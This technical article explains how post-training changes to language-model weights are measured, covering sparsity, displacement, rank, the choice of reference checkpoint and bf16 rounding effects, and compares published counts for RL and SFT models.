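# Weight-space measures of post-training change and how they depend on the reference checkpoint

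## Checkpoints, weight differences and how they are measured

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts in stages. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus, and post-training then turns it into an assistant or a problem solver. During training, developers save copies of all the weights, called checkpoints. Each weight in one checkpoint corresponds to a weight in any other checkpoint of the same model, so anyone who has two checkpoints can subtract the earlier from the later to see how the training in between changed the weights.

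A finding such as "reinforcement learning changed 20% of the weights" is hard to use without knowing which checkpoint the weights were compared with. Reinforcement learning (RL) means training by reward rather than by example. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) report that RL changed 5% to 30% of the weights, and they name a starting model for every RL model they examine. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, it is the DeepSeek-V3 base, a pretrained model. For Tülu 3, it is a model already fine-tuned on example answers, which had altered most of the weights. The percentages for both models appear in the same column, but the one for Tülu 3 excludes the changes from that earlier fine-tuning.

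### The stages of an open pipeline

Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), makes a good example because its developers publish nearly everything. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe each stage and release the intermediate checkpoints together with the final model of every stage. For the smaller reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think 7B, the order runs as follows. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

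| Stage | Training material | Checkpoint at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific PDFs, code | Stage 1 |
| Mid-training | 100 billion selected tokens | Stage 2 |
| Long-context extension | 50 billion tokens, a third of them from long documents | Olmo-3-1025-7B, the base model |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | about 2.3 million example answers | Think SFT |
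| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | a pool of 200,000 answer pairs | Think DPO |
| RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) | a pool of about 105,000 prompts | Olmo-3-7B-Think |

The larger base model is called Olmo-3-1125-32B. Ai2 also offers Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, which answers without writing a long chain of thought, and a set of RL-Zero models (Olmo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, -Code and others), which it trained with RL directly from the 7B base model, without SFT or DPO.

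Mid-training often coincides with annealing, the last part of pretraining, in which the learning rate (which scales each update) falls towards zero. In the simplest design, the rate stays constant through general pretraining and drops only during annealing, so there is a clear boundary between the two. Olmo 3 uses a different schedule. The 7B model's learning rate warmed up to a peak of 3 × 10⁻⁴, then followed a cosine curve down to a tenth of that by the end of the first stage. Its Stage 1 checkpoint is "pre-anneal" in the sense that mid-training had not begun, but most of the fall in learning rate had already happened.

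*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a specialised data mix introduced during the annealing phase of the previous generation, OLMo 2. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) re-ran that phase for the 1-billion-parameter model in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They report that it follows 4 trillion tokens of pretraining and consists of 50 billion tokens of mid-training over 23,852 updates, with the learning rate falling linearly to zero. Ai2 released the checkpoint from which the phase starts and three runs of it with the data in different orders.

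The three post-training methods differ in where the answers come from. In SFT, the model trains on prompts paired with complete answers written by people or other models, and each update raises the probability of the tokens in those answers. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 generated much of the reasoning in the SFT data for Olmo 3 Think.

DPO trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. Ettinger and colleagues took the better answers from Qwen 3 32B and the worse ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B, so the Think model learned from other models' text at this stage too.

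In RLVR, the model writes several answers to each prompt and a program scores them, for instance by comparing the result of a maths problem with the known solution. Training makes answers that score above their group's average more likely and the rest less likely. Olmo 3 adds a language-model judge for chat prompts, where no program can check the answer.

Authors disagree on whether DPO counts as RL. Mukherjee and colleagues include it among seven RL algorithms. Ettinger and colleagues treat it as preference tuning, a separate stage before RL, and Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, also reports it separately from RLVR. Of the ten RL models in Mukherjee and colleagues' main table, six come from methods that the table marks as off-policy, meaning they trained on a fixed set of answers rather than the model's current output. A claim about "RL" based on this table is therefore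 largely a claim about preference tuning.

Checkpoints can mostly be treated as points along a single training path, but some are made by averaging weights. Ai2 made the mid-trained 32B checkpoint by averaging two runs with different seeds, the 32B base by averaging three late checkpoints of the long-context run, and the Think SFT model by merging two runs with different learning rates. No training run produced those exact weights, so a difference that starts or ends at one of them includes the effect of the averaging as well as the effect of training.

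### The weight delta and its measures

Write θ_ref for the earlier checkpoint, strung out as one long list of *n* numbers, and θ_new for the later one. The weight delta is

$$\Delta = \theta_{\text{new}} - \theta_{\text{ref}}.$$

The earlier set of weights is the reference checkpoint, which papers also call the initial model, the anchor or the base. Δ is an incremental update if one training stage separates the two checkpoints and a cumulative update if several do. For example, subtracting the Think SFT weights from the Think DPO weights gives an incremental update. Subtracting Olmo-3-1025-7B from Olmo-3-7B-Think gives a cumulative update that covers all of post-training.

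Update sparsity is the share of weights that did not change,

$$\text{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\|\Delta\|_0}{n},$$

where ‖Δ‖₀ is the number of non-zero entries in the delta. "RL changed 20% of the weights" therefore means a sparsity of 80%. Somebody has to decide what counts as zero, though. Mukherjee and colleagues treat two values as equal if they differ by no more than 0.00001. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, object that a fixed tolerance can over- or undercount, and call a weight *w* unchanged when its new value *ŵ* satisfies

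$$|\hat w - w| \le 10^{-3}\,\max(|w|, |\hat w|),$$

which for their models amounts to bit-for-bit equality. The dispute arises from bf16, the 16-bit number format in which most open models come, since its coarse steps can swallow a small update whole.

At any threshold, sparsity does not reflect the size of a change, so a weight that barely crossed the threshold counts as much as one that doubled. It also does not reflect how a weight changed during training. In a run with PRIME, an on-policy RL algorithm, Mukherjee and colleagues found that 72% of the weights never received an update, while another 8% received gradients that cancelled out by the end. The delta alone cannot distinguish these two groups.

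Relative displacement measures how far the weights moved as a fraction of their own size:

$$\text{displacement} = \frac{\|\Delta\|}{\|\theta_{\text{ref}}\|}, \qquad \|x\| = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i x_i^2}.$$

Shiromani measures each stage of Olmo 3's training from the checkpoint before it and obtains about 0.37 for long stretches of pretraining, about 0.15 for SFT, and between 0.0006 and 0.0015 for RL-Zero. SFT thus moved the weights at least a hundred times as far as RL-Zero did. The measure does not show where the weights changed or in which direction, so a change spread over every layer can give the same value as one confined to a single matrix, and so can two runs that moved the weights in opposite directions.

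For direction there is the cosine between two deltas,

$$\cos(\Delta_a, \Delta_b) = \frac{\Delta_a \cdot \Delta_b}{\|\Delta_a\|\,\|\Delta_b\|},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. It discards size completely. It also needs a sense of scale, because in very many dimensions two random directions are almost exactly at right angles. With 7 billion weights a chance cosine is typically around 0.00001, so a value of 0.01, which looks like nothing, would be far outside chance.

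The other measures take one weight matrix at a time and rest on the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Each piece of a delta's singular value decomposition has an input direction *vᵢ*, an output direction *uᵢ* and a singular value σᵢ that gives its strength. The rank of a delta is the number of its non-zero singular values, and the delta has full rank when that number equals the matrix's smaller dimension. Mukherjee and colleagues report average ranks between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum for four RL models whose updates were sparse.

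A delta can be both sparse and full-rank because sparsity and rank are nearly independent. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a delta that changes every diagonal entry and nothing else leaves 99.98% of the entries unchanged, yet it has full rank. Adding the same nonzero number to every entry changes all of them, but the resulting delta has rank one.

Plain rank is fragile too, since a trace of noise on top of a rank-one delta is generally enough to make it full-rank. Effective rank tries to repair this by counting only the directions that carry most of the size. One common version takes the smallest *k* for which

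$$\sum_{i \le k} \sigma_i^2 \;\ge\; \tau \sum_i \sigma_i^2,$$

with τ set at, say, 0.9 or 0.99. The result depends on τ, and other versions use the entropy of the singular values instead, so effective ranks from different papers may not be comparable.

Principal angles compare the strongest directions of the whole weight matrix before and after training. Put the top *k* output directions of the reference matrix side by side as the columns of *U*, and those of the later matrix as the columns of *U′*. The angles φᵢ between the two subspaces then follow from

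$$\cos\varphi_i = \sigma_i(U^{\top} U').$$

If every angle is zero, the leading subspace did not change. Zhu and colleagues use these angles, for input and output directions, to argue that RLVR rotates the leading subspaces less than SFT does. The angles do not measure changes outside the top *k* directions. They can also exaggerate a change, because when the *k*-th singular value and the next one are almost equal, a tiny delta can swap their order and push an angle towards 90 degrees.

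Finally, the normalized change in singular values, a form of what Zhu and colleagues call spectral drift, is

$$\frac{\|\sigma(W_{\text{new}}) - \sigma(W_{\text{ref}})\|}{\|\sigma(W_{\text{ref}})\|},$$

where σ(W) lists the singular values from largest to smallest. A pure rotation of the matrix may alter every weight in it and leave this quantity at zero. There is a second catch. By a classical inequality the normalized change can never exceed the relative displacement of the same matrix, so a stage that barely moves the weights must also barely change their singular values, whatever direction it takes. A finding that RL preserves the spectrum better than SFT is therefore weak evidence about direction unless the two deltas are of similar size.

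### A worked example

Let one stage of training change a 2-by-2 matrix as follows, leaving rounding aside:

$$W_{\text{ref}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.1 \\ -0.2 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_{\text{new}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.403 & 0.1 \\ -0.2 & 0.204 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0.003 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.004 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Two of the four weights stayed the same, so the sparsity is 50%. The norm of Δ is √(0.003² + 0.004²) = 0.005 and the norm of the reference matrix is √(0.16 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.5, which gives a relative displacement of 0.01. The singular values of Δ are 0.004 and 0.003, both nonzero, so the rank is 2, the maximum. The larger one accounts for 64% of the squared norm of Δ, so the effective rank is 2 at τ = 0.9 and 1 at τ = 0.6. The singular values of the weight matrix go from 0.4472 and 0.2236 to 0.4499 and 0.2272, a normalized change of about 0.009, just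 under the relative displacement.

Now suppose the stage had added 0.0025 to all four weights. The displacement is again 0.01, but the sparsity drops to zero and the rank to 1, and the cosine between this delta and the first one is 0.7. Had it added only 0.000025 to each, the delta would still be fully dense under the tolerance of Mukherjee and colleagues, with a displacement of 0.0001. (A model stored in bf16 could not hold changes that small in weights of this size.)

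### What "base model" can mean

All of these measures need a reference, usually "the base model". Olmo-3-1025-7B had already been trained on task data, although the term "base model" suggests one trained only on general text. In the mid-training mix that Ettinger and colleagues list, synthetic maths and code each make up about a fifth of the tokens, written-out reasoning about 8% and instruction data about 6%. The instruction data include 1.1 billion tokens from the Tülu 3 SFT set, which Ai2 originally assembled for post-training. Ettinger and colleagues included these data deliberately, to prepare the model for the later stages. The long-context stage takes two thirds of its tokens from the same mix.

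On Ai2's combined maths benchmark, the 7B model scored 23.5 after pretraining, 59.8 after mid-training and 54.4 after the long-context stage. A delta measured from the released base therefore leaves out training during which the maths score more than doubled, and which partly used the kind of data that SFT uses. Whether the delta should include that training depends on the question being studied, not on which checkpoint is called "base".

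Some authors use "base" for whatever checkpoint a training run started from. The "Base Model" column in Zhu and colleagues' comparison of SFT and RLVR includes Qwen3-8B-Base, which is a base in the usual sense, but also Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT and a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek R1. The first row of the same table lists that distilled model as a product of SFT. Shiromani defines a delta as the difference between a fine-tuned model and "its base", and gives a DPO model minus an SFT model as an example.

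Model families also differ in which training stages their base checkpoints include. Ettinger and colleagues note that Llama 3.1 went through long-context extension before mid-training, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 after mid-training, and GLM 4.5 only after SFT. A cumulative update measured from the GLM 4.5 base would therefore include a context extension that the same measurement on Olmo 3 leaves out.

Researchers often cannot choose their reference checkpoint. Qwen 3 32B, one of the main models that Ettinger and colleagues compare with their own, has no released base model. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied six open-weight base models alongside their post-trained versions, but had checkpoints from the separate post-training stages for only two. Developers who release weights but not the training process typically publish final models, so the earliest reference available to outsiders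 tends to be a base model that has already been annealed. Measuring from an earlier point requires Olmo, Marin, Apertus or another family that releases intermediate checkpoints.

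## Released models: weights left unchanged by RL and by SFT

The claim that RL changes few weights comes from publicly released models. In May 2025, Mukherjee and colleagues compared pairs of checkpoints from Hugging Face. Using a tolerance of 0.00001, they found that RL and preference training left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left 6% to 15% unchanged.

### The original counts

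The table lists eight of the ten RL models and the checkpoint Mukherjee and colleagues compared each one with. KTO and ORPO are off-policy methods like DPO, while PPO and GRPO are on-policy like PRIME.

| Later model | Method | Reference | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | DPO | Tülu 3 8B SFT | 81.4% |
| Tülu 3 70B DPO | DPO | Tülu 3 70B SFT | 95.2% |
| Eurus-7b-kto | KTO | Eurus-7b-sft | 96.0% |
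| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | PRIME | Eurus-2-7b-sft | 77.0% |
| math-shepherd-mistral-7b-rl | PPO | mistral-7b-sft | 80.8% |
| deepseek-math-7b-rl | GRPO | deepseek-math-7b-instruct | 68.5% |
| mistral-orpo-beta | ORPO | Mistral 7B v0.1 (pretrained) | 76.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | DeepSeek-V3 base (pretrained) | 86.0% |

Eight of the ten references are models that had already had SFT or other instruction training, so the counts for those pairs cover only the last stage. The other two are pretrained models, and their RL versions kept 76.9% and 86.0% of the weights unchanged, well inside the overall range. A high share of unchanged weights therefore does not require an SFT model as the reference. The Mistral row is especially informative because ORPO combines SFT and preference training in a single stage, so its delta includes some imitation of example answers. However, a sibling model, mistral-orpo-alpha,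 kept only 53.2% unchanged, a figure that appears in the appendix and is below the range that Mukherjee and colleagues state for RL.

One row of the main table probably shows another model's figure. It gives 86.5% for Llama 3 8B Instruct paired with a model trained from it by SimPO, another preference method. The appendix gives 76.4% for that SimPO model and 86.5% for Llama-3-Base-8B-SFT-SimPO, which, judging by its name, started from a different checkpoint. Either value supports the general finding, but the row isn't reliable evidence of how the reference affects the result.

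The range for SFT comes from only three pairs: Tülu 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters, each measured from its Llama 3.1 base, and Eurus-2-7B-SFT, measured from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. For all three models, the later RL or DPO stage is measured from the SFT checkpoint. This is a fair way to measure each stage, but it doesn't show how much of the gap between them would remain if both had started from the same weights.

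Mukherjee and colleagues also observe that larger models in a family tend to have a higher share of unchanged weights, and the two Tülu models fit this pattern. They add that the training configurations are not always available. The 70B model's higher share could therefore come from its size, a different learning rate, or both.

### The count repeated on newer models

In November 2025, Zhu and colleagues repeated the count on reasoning models, most of them trained on maths or code. They found that RL left 36% to 92% of the weights bit-for-bit unchanged, while SFT left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged.

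| Later model | Method | Reference | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SFT | "Qwen-1.5B" | 2.8% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | GRPO | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 53.8% |
| NV-ProRL-v2 | Reinforce++ | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 36.3% |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | SFT | Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.6% |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B | GRPO | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | 69.5% |
| UniReason-Qwen3-14B-think-SFT | SFT | Qwen3-14B-Base | 18.8% |
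| UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL | GRPO | Qwen3-14B-Base | 68.3% |
| UloRL-A3B | GRPO | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 91.7% |

The shares of weights left unchanged by RL are lower than in the earlier count. Zhu and colleagues take this as a reason to use a criterion suited to bf16 and to re-examine current models. But the two counts have no models in common, so the drop combines the effects of a stricter criterion and different training runs. They describe RL's shares as an order of magnitude higher than SFT's, which fits most rows, but the highest SFT share is about half the lowest RL share. The comparison also includes only three SFT models.

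Five of the RL models started from the same distilled 1.5B model, and their shares of unchanged weights range from 36.3% to 53.8%. The share therefore varies by more than 17 points even when the reference, model size and criterion are fixed. The two lowest shares belong to Nvidia's ProRL models, which come from an unusually long training effort of more than 3,000 steps on maths, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following.

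The reference checkpoint for the distilled model's own row is less certain. "Qwen-1.5B" could mean any of several releases of that size, so the name alone does not identify which weights Zhu and colleagues subtracted.

### SFT and RL from the same starting point

In Klear-Reasoner, SFT left 0.6% of the weights unchanged from Qwen3-8B-Base, and RL left 69.5% unchanged from the SFT model. Hardly any of the final model's weights can match the base model's, unless RL happened to undo SFT's changes exactly, so the 69.5% alone would be misleading about the total change from the base.

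The gap might also partly reflect the stages' different starting points, since RL might have changed far more weights if the developers had applied it to the base. The UniReason pair is evidence against this, because the gap remains even though both models started from Qwen3-14B-Base and trained on maths. SFT left 18.8% of weights unchanged and RL left 68.3%. SFT therefore changed about 2.6 times as many weights as RL, compared with 3.3 times for Klear-Reasoner.

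Some other comparisons of this kind combine models from different developers. GT-Qwen3-8B-Base, an RL model for maths, started from Qwen3-8B-Base, as did Klear's SFT model and a model that Zhu and colleagues trained themselves with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. RL left 79.9% of the weights unchanged in GT-Qwen3-8B-Base and 79.7% in the DAPO model.

*Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines seven RL models and six that it classifies as SFT, using the same tolerance as Mukherjee and colleagues. Shiromani compares Olmo 3's Think SFT model with its RL-Zero models, all of which started from the released 7B base.

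| Shared reference | Unchanged after SFT | Unchanged after RL | Criterion | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 18.8% | 68.3% | identical | Zhu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.6% | 79.7%, 79.9% | identical | Zhu and colleagues |
| Olmo-3-1025-7B | 1% | 53% to 72% (five models) | identical | Shiromani |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 3.2%, 21.8% | 46.5%, 76.7%, 85.7% | within 0.00001 | Wu and colleagues |
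| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 12.1%, 60.4% | 70.3% to 77.4% (four models) | within 0.00001 | Wu and colleagues |

For each of the five references, every RL model left a larger share of its weights unchanged than every SFT model did. The gap between the closest RL and SFT models ranges from 10 to 79 percentage points across the references. This is better evidence than the original table because a different starting point cannot explain any of these gaps.

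The margin is smallest for MiniMath, an SFT model that kept 60.4% of its weights unchanged. An RL model in the same study, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with an algorithm called GPG, kept 46.5%, so SFT does not always produce a denser update than RL. Wu and colleagues describe MiniMath's training only as SFT on maths. It could have used a low learning rate, a small dataset or answers close to what the model would have written anyway.

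Their lowest SFT figure, 2.3%, comes from comparing Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that its developers made by further pretraining on maths. This row therefore belongs with mid-training rather than with SFT.

Rows of the table that use different criteria are not directly comparable. Zhu and Wu both measured DeepScaleR and its coding counterpart, DeepCoder, from the same distilled model. For DeepScaleR, 53.8% of weights count as unchanged when the values must be identical, and 77.4% when they must match within the tolerance. For DeepCoder, the shares are 45.5% and 70.3%. The choice of criterion alone can account for a difference of about 24 points.

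Olmo 3 also allows the opposite comparison, in which the method stays roughly constant and the reference changes. Unlike RL-Zero, the RLVR stages of the Instruct and Think models came after SFT and DPO. Shiromani finds that they left 61% and 68% of the weights unchanged, within the range for RL-Zero. If prior SFT made RL updates much sparser, these percentages should be higher than the RL-Zero range. However, the recipes also differ, and the effect of those differences could have cancelled out an effect of prior SFT.

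### Where the changed weights are

Mukherjee and colleagues broke down their count by layer for one DPO model and one PRIME model. The share of unchanged weights was similar across all the transformer layers, and across the attention and feed-forward matrices within each layer. The exception was the layer normalization weights, which rescale the signals inside each layer and hardly changed. They make up well under a thousandth of a model's weights, so they have almost no effect on its overall share.

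Wu and colleagues find similar results for 7B models and also count changed weights in the token embeddings, which turn each token into a list of numbers, and the output head, which turns the final numbers into token probabilities. RL changed little in either, and the share of changed weights was fairly constant across the layers in between. SFT also left the embeddings and normalization weights mostly unchanged, but it changed the output head substantially. They attribute the change in the output head to direct supervision on labels but do not test this explanation.

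Embeddings can stay unchanged for reasons unrelated to the training method. In Shiromani's own SFT and DPO runs on Qwen2.5-7B, which kept a 32-bit copy of the weights, about 4% to 5% of the weights did not change. These were the vocabulary rows of tokens that training never used. Some of the unchanged weights in released SFT models may also come from unused tokens. When only 6% of a model's weights are unchanged, a few percentage points from such rows would be much of the total.

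Changes that are spread evenly over layers can still be spread unevenly inside a matrix. Zhu and colleagues compared the five RL models that share the distilled 1.5B reference and mapped the changed weights in the thirteenth layer. The changed weights formed stripes along rows in the attention mechanism's query, key and value matrices and along columns in its output matrix. The stripes were in similar places in all five models, even though the models were trained on different datasets and with several RL algorithms.

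To quantify the agreement, they divided the number of weights changed in both runs of each pair by the number changed in at least one. The average ratio ranged from 0.55 to 0.60 across the seven matrices of that layer. It would have been between 0.37 and 0.47 if each run had changed as many weights as it did, but at independently chosen positions.

The overlap is clearer under the looser criterion. Wu and colleagues report that 18.45% of all weights changed in both DeepScaleR and DeepCoder. DeepScaleR changed 22.6% in total, so about 80% of its changed weights also changed in DeepCoder, compared with the 30% expected by chance. Some of this agreement arises because both runs started from the same weights, and in bf16 a small update is more likely to change a small weight than a large one.

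Wu and colleagues also tracked the share of unchanged weights during training, using published checkpoints of 1B and 4B models from the EvoLM project. The share fell gradually during PPO training, while accuracy went up and down. A released model shows the share only at the step where its developers stopped, so two runs with identical settings could have different shares simply because one stopped earlier.

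### The conflicting figures for Zephyr

Zephyr 7B is a chat model made from Mistral 7B by SFT and then DPO. Mukherjee and colleagues present it as an example of preference training that changed nearly all the weights. They report 7.7% of weights unchanged in their table and 6.8% in their text, for what seems to be the same result. Shiromani subtracted the published SFT model from the published DPO model and found 26% unchanged.

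The difference in criterion makes this discrepancy harder to explain. Shiromani counts only identical weights, while Mukherjee and colleagues also count weights that differ by less than a tolerance. For the same two files, Mukherjee and colleagues' share of unchanged weights would therefore have to be at least 26%. The two counts agree closely for Tülu 3 8B DPO, where Shiromani reports 76% and Mukherjee and colleagues obtain 76.04% at their smallest tolerance.

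The low figure could come from a different reference checkpoint. Mukherjee and colleagues present Zephyr as a case of DPO without prior SFT, which suggests that they may have measured its update from pretrained Mistral 7B. The delta would then include Zephyr's SFT stage, and 7.7% would be an ordinary value for a cumulative update. However, they do not name the initial model, and Zephyr is missing from their appendix on tolerances and their list of pairs for the SFT comparison. The published information would also fit a training run of their own, a difference in file format or an error, so the cause remains unknown.

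The 6.8% in the text may have been copied by mistake from a neighbouring row. The same table lists 6.8% under both SFT and DPO for models called Llama-3.1-8B-SFT. The DPO row has no documented starting point either, so the claim that DPO can produce dense updates rests on two rows whose references nobody can check.

In Shiromani's measurements, Zephyr still has the least sparse update of the released RL and DPO models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The others leave between 53% and 79% of their weights unchanged from the checkpoint just before RL or DPO. Zephyr is therefore unusual with an SFT reference too, but much less so than the 7.7% figure suggests.

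### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and its number format

Mukherjee and colleagues' argument relies heavily on DeepSeek-R1-Zero, in which RL left 86.0% of the weights unchanged. The reference is a pretrained model, so prior SFT cannot explain the result, and the run lasted about 8,000 steps, more than 20 times as long as their PRIME run.

The exact value for R1-Zero is less certain than it appears in the table. Mukherjee and colleagues state that all the models they used are in bf16, but DeepSeek published both V3 and R1-Zero in FP8, an 8-bit format, so a bf16 comparison has to start from converted files. Conversion does not restore the precision lost in rounding to FP8. The steps between neighbouring FP8 values are about sixteen times as coarse as those of bf16, so an update that would change a bf16 weight can leave the FP8 weight unchanged.

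DeepSeek's file format also has an effect in the other direction, because each block of weights shares a scale factor, and a slight change in that factor shifts every non-zero weight in the block. Mukherjee and colleagues do not describe how they converted the files, and they report results at smaller tolerances for twelve models but not for R1-Zero. The 86.0% could therefore be too high or too low, and it should not be ranked against the figures for the bf16 models. The case for sparse RL from a pretrained reference does not depend on this figure, since the Olmo and Qwen3 models show the same pattern.

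### How far released models can settle the matter

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (Balashov, 2025) should not count as independent confirmation of the results of Mukherjee and colleagues, because it has no identifiable training runs of its own. It reports the same range of 5% to 30% changed weights for the same families of models, and its test scores match theirs to the decimal, including the results by difficulty level. Its sparsity table gives 68.5% and 95.2% for Eurus-2, which are the earlier paper's figures for DeepSeek-Math and Tülu 3 70B. Balashov's text gives different values for Eurus-2 from those in the table.

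The measurements by Zhu, Wu and Shiromani confirm that the pattern exists in released models. They can't show that reward-based training causes it, because SFT and RL can also differ in the amount and source of data, the number of updates, the batch size and the learning rate.

Learning rate is the most obvious alternative explanation. When Zhu and colleagues raised it in an RL run, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. None of the three tables of released models lists learning rates, so they can't show whether an SFT model changed more weights because it imitated answers or because each of its updates was larger. Pairs with a shared reference have the same problem. The two UniReason models have the same base and subject, but the table doesn't show whether their developers matched the learning rate or the length of training.

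Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that RL may preserve a model's earlier abilities better than SFT because it updates fewer weights. Comparing released checkpoints cannot distinguish this explanation from others. Training with a low learning rate on data close to the model's own output could both leave more weights unchanged and reduce forgetting, without the first effect causing the second. Wu and colleagues note that SFT and RL models trained from the same base are hard to find, which limits controlled comparisons. Pairs that also match in data and training settings would be even harder to find among models released by different teams.

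## How number format and threshold create unchanged weights

A weight saved in bf16 can appear unchanged even though training changed it. Whether this happens depends on the weight's magnitude, the learning rate, the number of steps and how the training program stores weights.

### The spacing of bf16 values

A bf16 number has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. The exponent places the number between two neighbouring powers of two, and the fraction picks one of 128 evenly spaced values in that interval. For a weight *w* with 2^e ≤ |*w*| < 2^(e+1), the gap between neighbouring values is therefore

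$$\text{gap}(w) = 2^{\,e-7}.$$

The gap doubles at every power of two, so it always lies between 0.39% and 0.78% of the weight.

In bf16, neighbouring values between 2⁻⁶ (0.015625) and 2⁻⁵ (0.03125) are 2⁻¹³ apart, or about 0.000122. The closest value to 0.02 is 0.0200195, and the next one up is 0.0201416. Conversion to bf16 normally rounds to the nearest value, so a weight stored as 0.0200195 stays the same until it passes the midpoint between the two. Starting from exactly 0.0200195, it has to increase by about 0.000061, or 0.3% of its size. If each training step increases it by 0.000001, that takes about 61 steps.

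| Weight near | Gap | Drift needed | Steps of 0.000001 | Steps of 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.0000153 | 0.0000076 | 8 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.000122 | 0.000061 | 61 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 0.000977 | 0.000488 | 488 | 49 |

Real steps rarely all point the same way. When their signs are random, the net drift grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so a weight near 0.02 would typically need about 3,700 steps of 0.000001 to drift far enough to change its stored value. After a few hundred steps, a weight pushed steadily in one direction may therefore have a new stored value, while an equally large weight pushed back and forth may not.

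### Learning rate and the size of a step

The learning rate matters so much because of Adam, the optimizer that most language models train with. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient, *m*, and a running average of its square, *v*. Leaving out a tiny constant, the update is

$$\Delta w = -\,\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}},$$

where η is the learning rate. Multiplying every gradient by ten leaves the fraction as it was. If a weight's gradient is steady, the fraction is close to 1 and the weight moves by about η at each step. If the gradient keeps changing sign, the fraction is smaller.

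Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, prove an upper limit for the step:

$$|\Delta w| \le \eta\,\sqrt{\frac{1-\beta_1}{1-\beta_2}}.$$

Here β₁ and β₂ set how slowly old gradients fade from the two averages. The limit is 10η at the usual software defaults and about 1.4η at the settings common in language-model training. The step reached only 6.6η even with an artificial sequence of 100,000 near-zero gradients followed by large ones.

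Half the gap between adjacent bf16 values is at most |*w*|/256, so a single step of size η usually changes the stored value only if the weight is smaller than about 256η. At a learning rate of 0.000003, typical for RL, this limit is about 0.0008. In the five models that Miahi and Belilovsky checked, the median weight was between 0.010 and 0.018, and 95% to 98% of the weights were above the limit.

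They then used GRPO to train five instruction-tuned Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on maths problems. They trained each model for 400 steps at this learning rate, with four random seeds. After every step they converted the weights to bf16, compared them with the previous step, and found that about 99% of the stored values had stayed the same. Missing gradients cannot explain this, because about 99% of the weights had received a non-zero gradient. Mukherjee and colleagues reported that 72% of the weights in their PRIME run never received an update, which is hard to reconcile with the GRPO result unless their count missed updates that were lost to rounding or fell within their tolerance.

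The 99% describes consecutive steps, so it is not comparable with the shares for released models, which cover a whole training run. Miahi and Belilovsky found that more than 97% of the weights were unchanged after 32 steps. If a random 1% changed at each step, only about 72% would be unchanged by then, so much the same weights must be changing repeatedly, or weights must be switching back to earlier values.

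In their learning-rate sweep, higher rates left fewer stored values unchanged, but GRPO became unstable above about 0.000005, so every stable run had a high share of unchanged values. In the first 20 steps of training, as the rate rose from zero to its full value, the unchanged share fell from nearly 100% to about 98%. It then recovered to between 99% and 99.5% while the rate stayed constant. They attribute the recovery to Adam's two averages settling, so the learning rate is the main control on the share but not the only one.

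### Master weights

The effect of an update too small for bf16 depends on how the training program stores the weights. In the standard arrangement, the optimizer keeps fp32 master weights and makes a bf16 copy for computation and release. Near 0.02, neighbouring fp32 values are only about 0.000000002 apart, so the master weight changes with every step of 0.000001. These small changes accumulate in the master weight, so the bf16 copy stays the same for about 61 steps in one direction and then jumps to the next value.

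Some programs store the weights in bf16 and keep no higher-precision master copy. Rounding then erases each small update as soon as the optimizer applies it, so the next step starts from the old value. A thousand steps of 0.000001 would leave a weight of 0.02 unchanged.

If the program keeps and releases the weights in fp32, almost every weight with a non-zero gradient ends up with a different value. Hardly any weights are then the same in both checkpoints, whatever the training method.

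A bf16 file doesn't show whether its developers used master weights. Shiromani describes training without them as a common setup that results from loading a model in bf16 and passing it to a trainer with mixed precision switched on. He measured the effect by training Qwen2.5-0.5B for 600 steps with SFT and with DPO, each with and without master weights. The limit in the table is the magnitude above which a bf16 weight is too large to be changed by an update equal to the learning rate.

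| Learning rate | Limit without master weights | Unchanged, SFT | Unchanged, DPO | With master weights, either method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000005 | 0.0001 to 0.0003 | 99% | 99% | 0% |
| 0.000005 | 0.0013 to 0.0026 | 90% | 91% | 0% |
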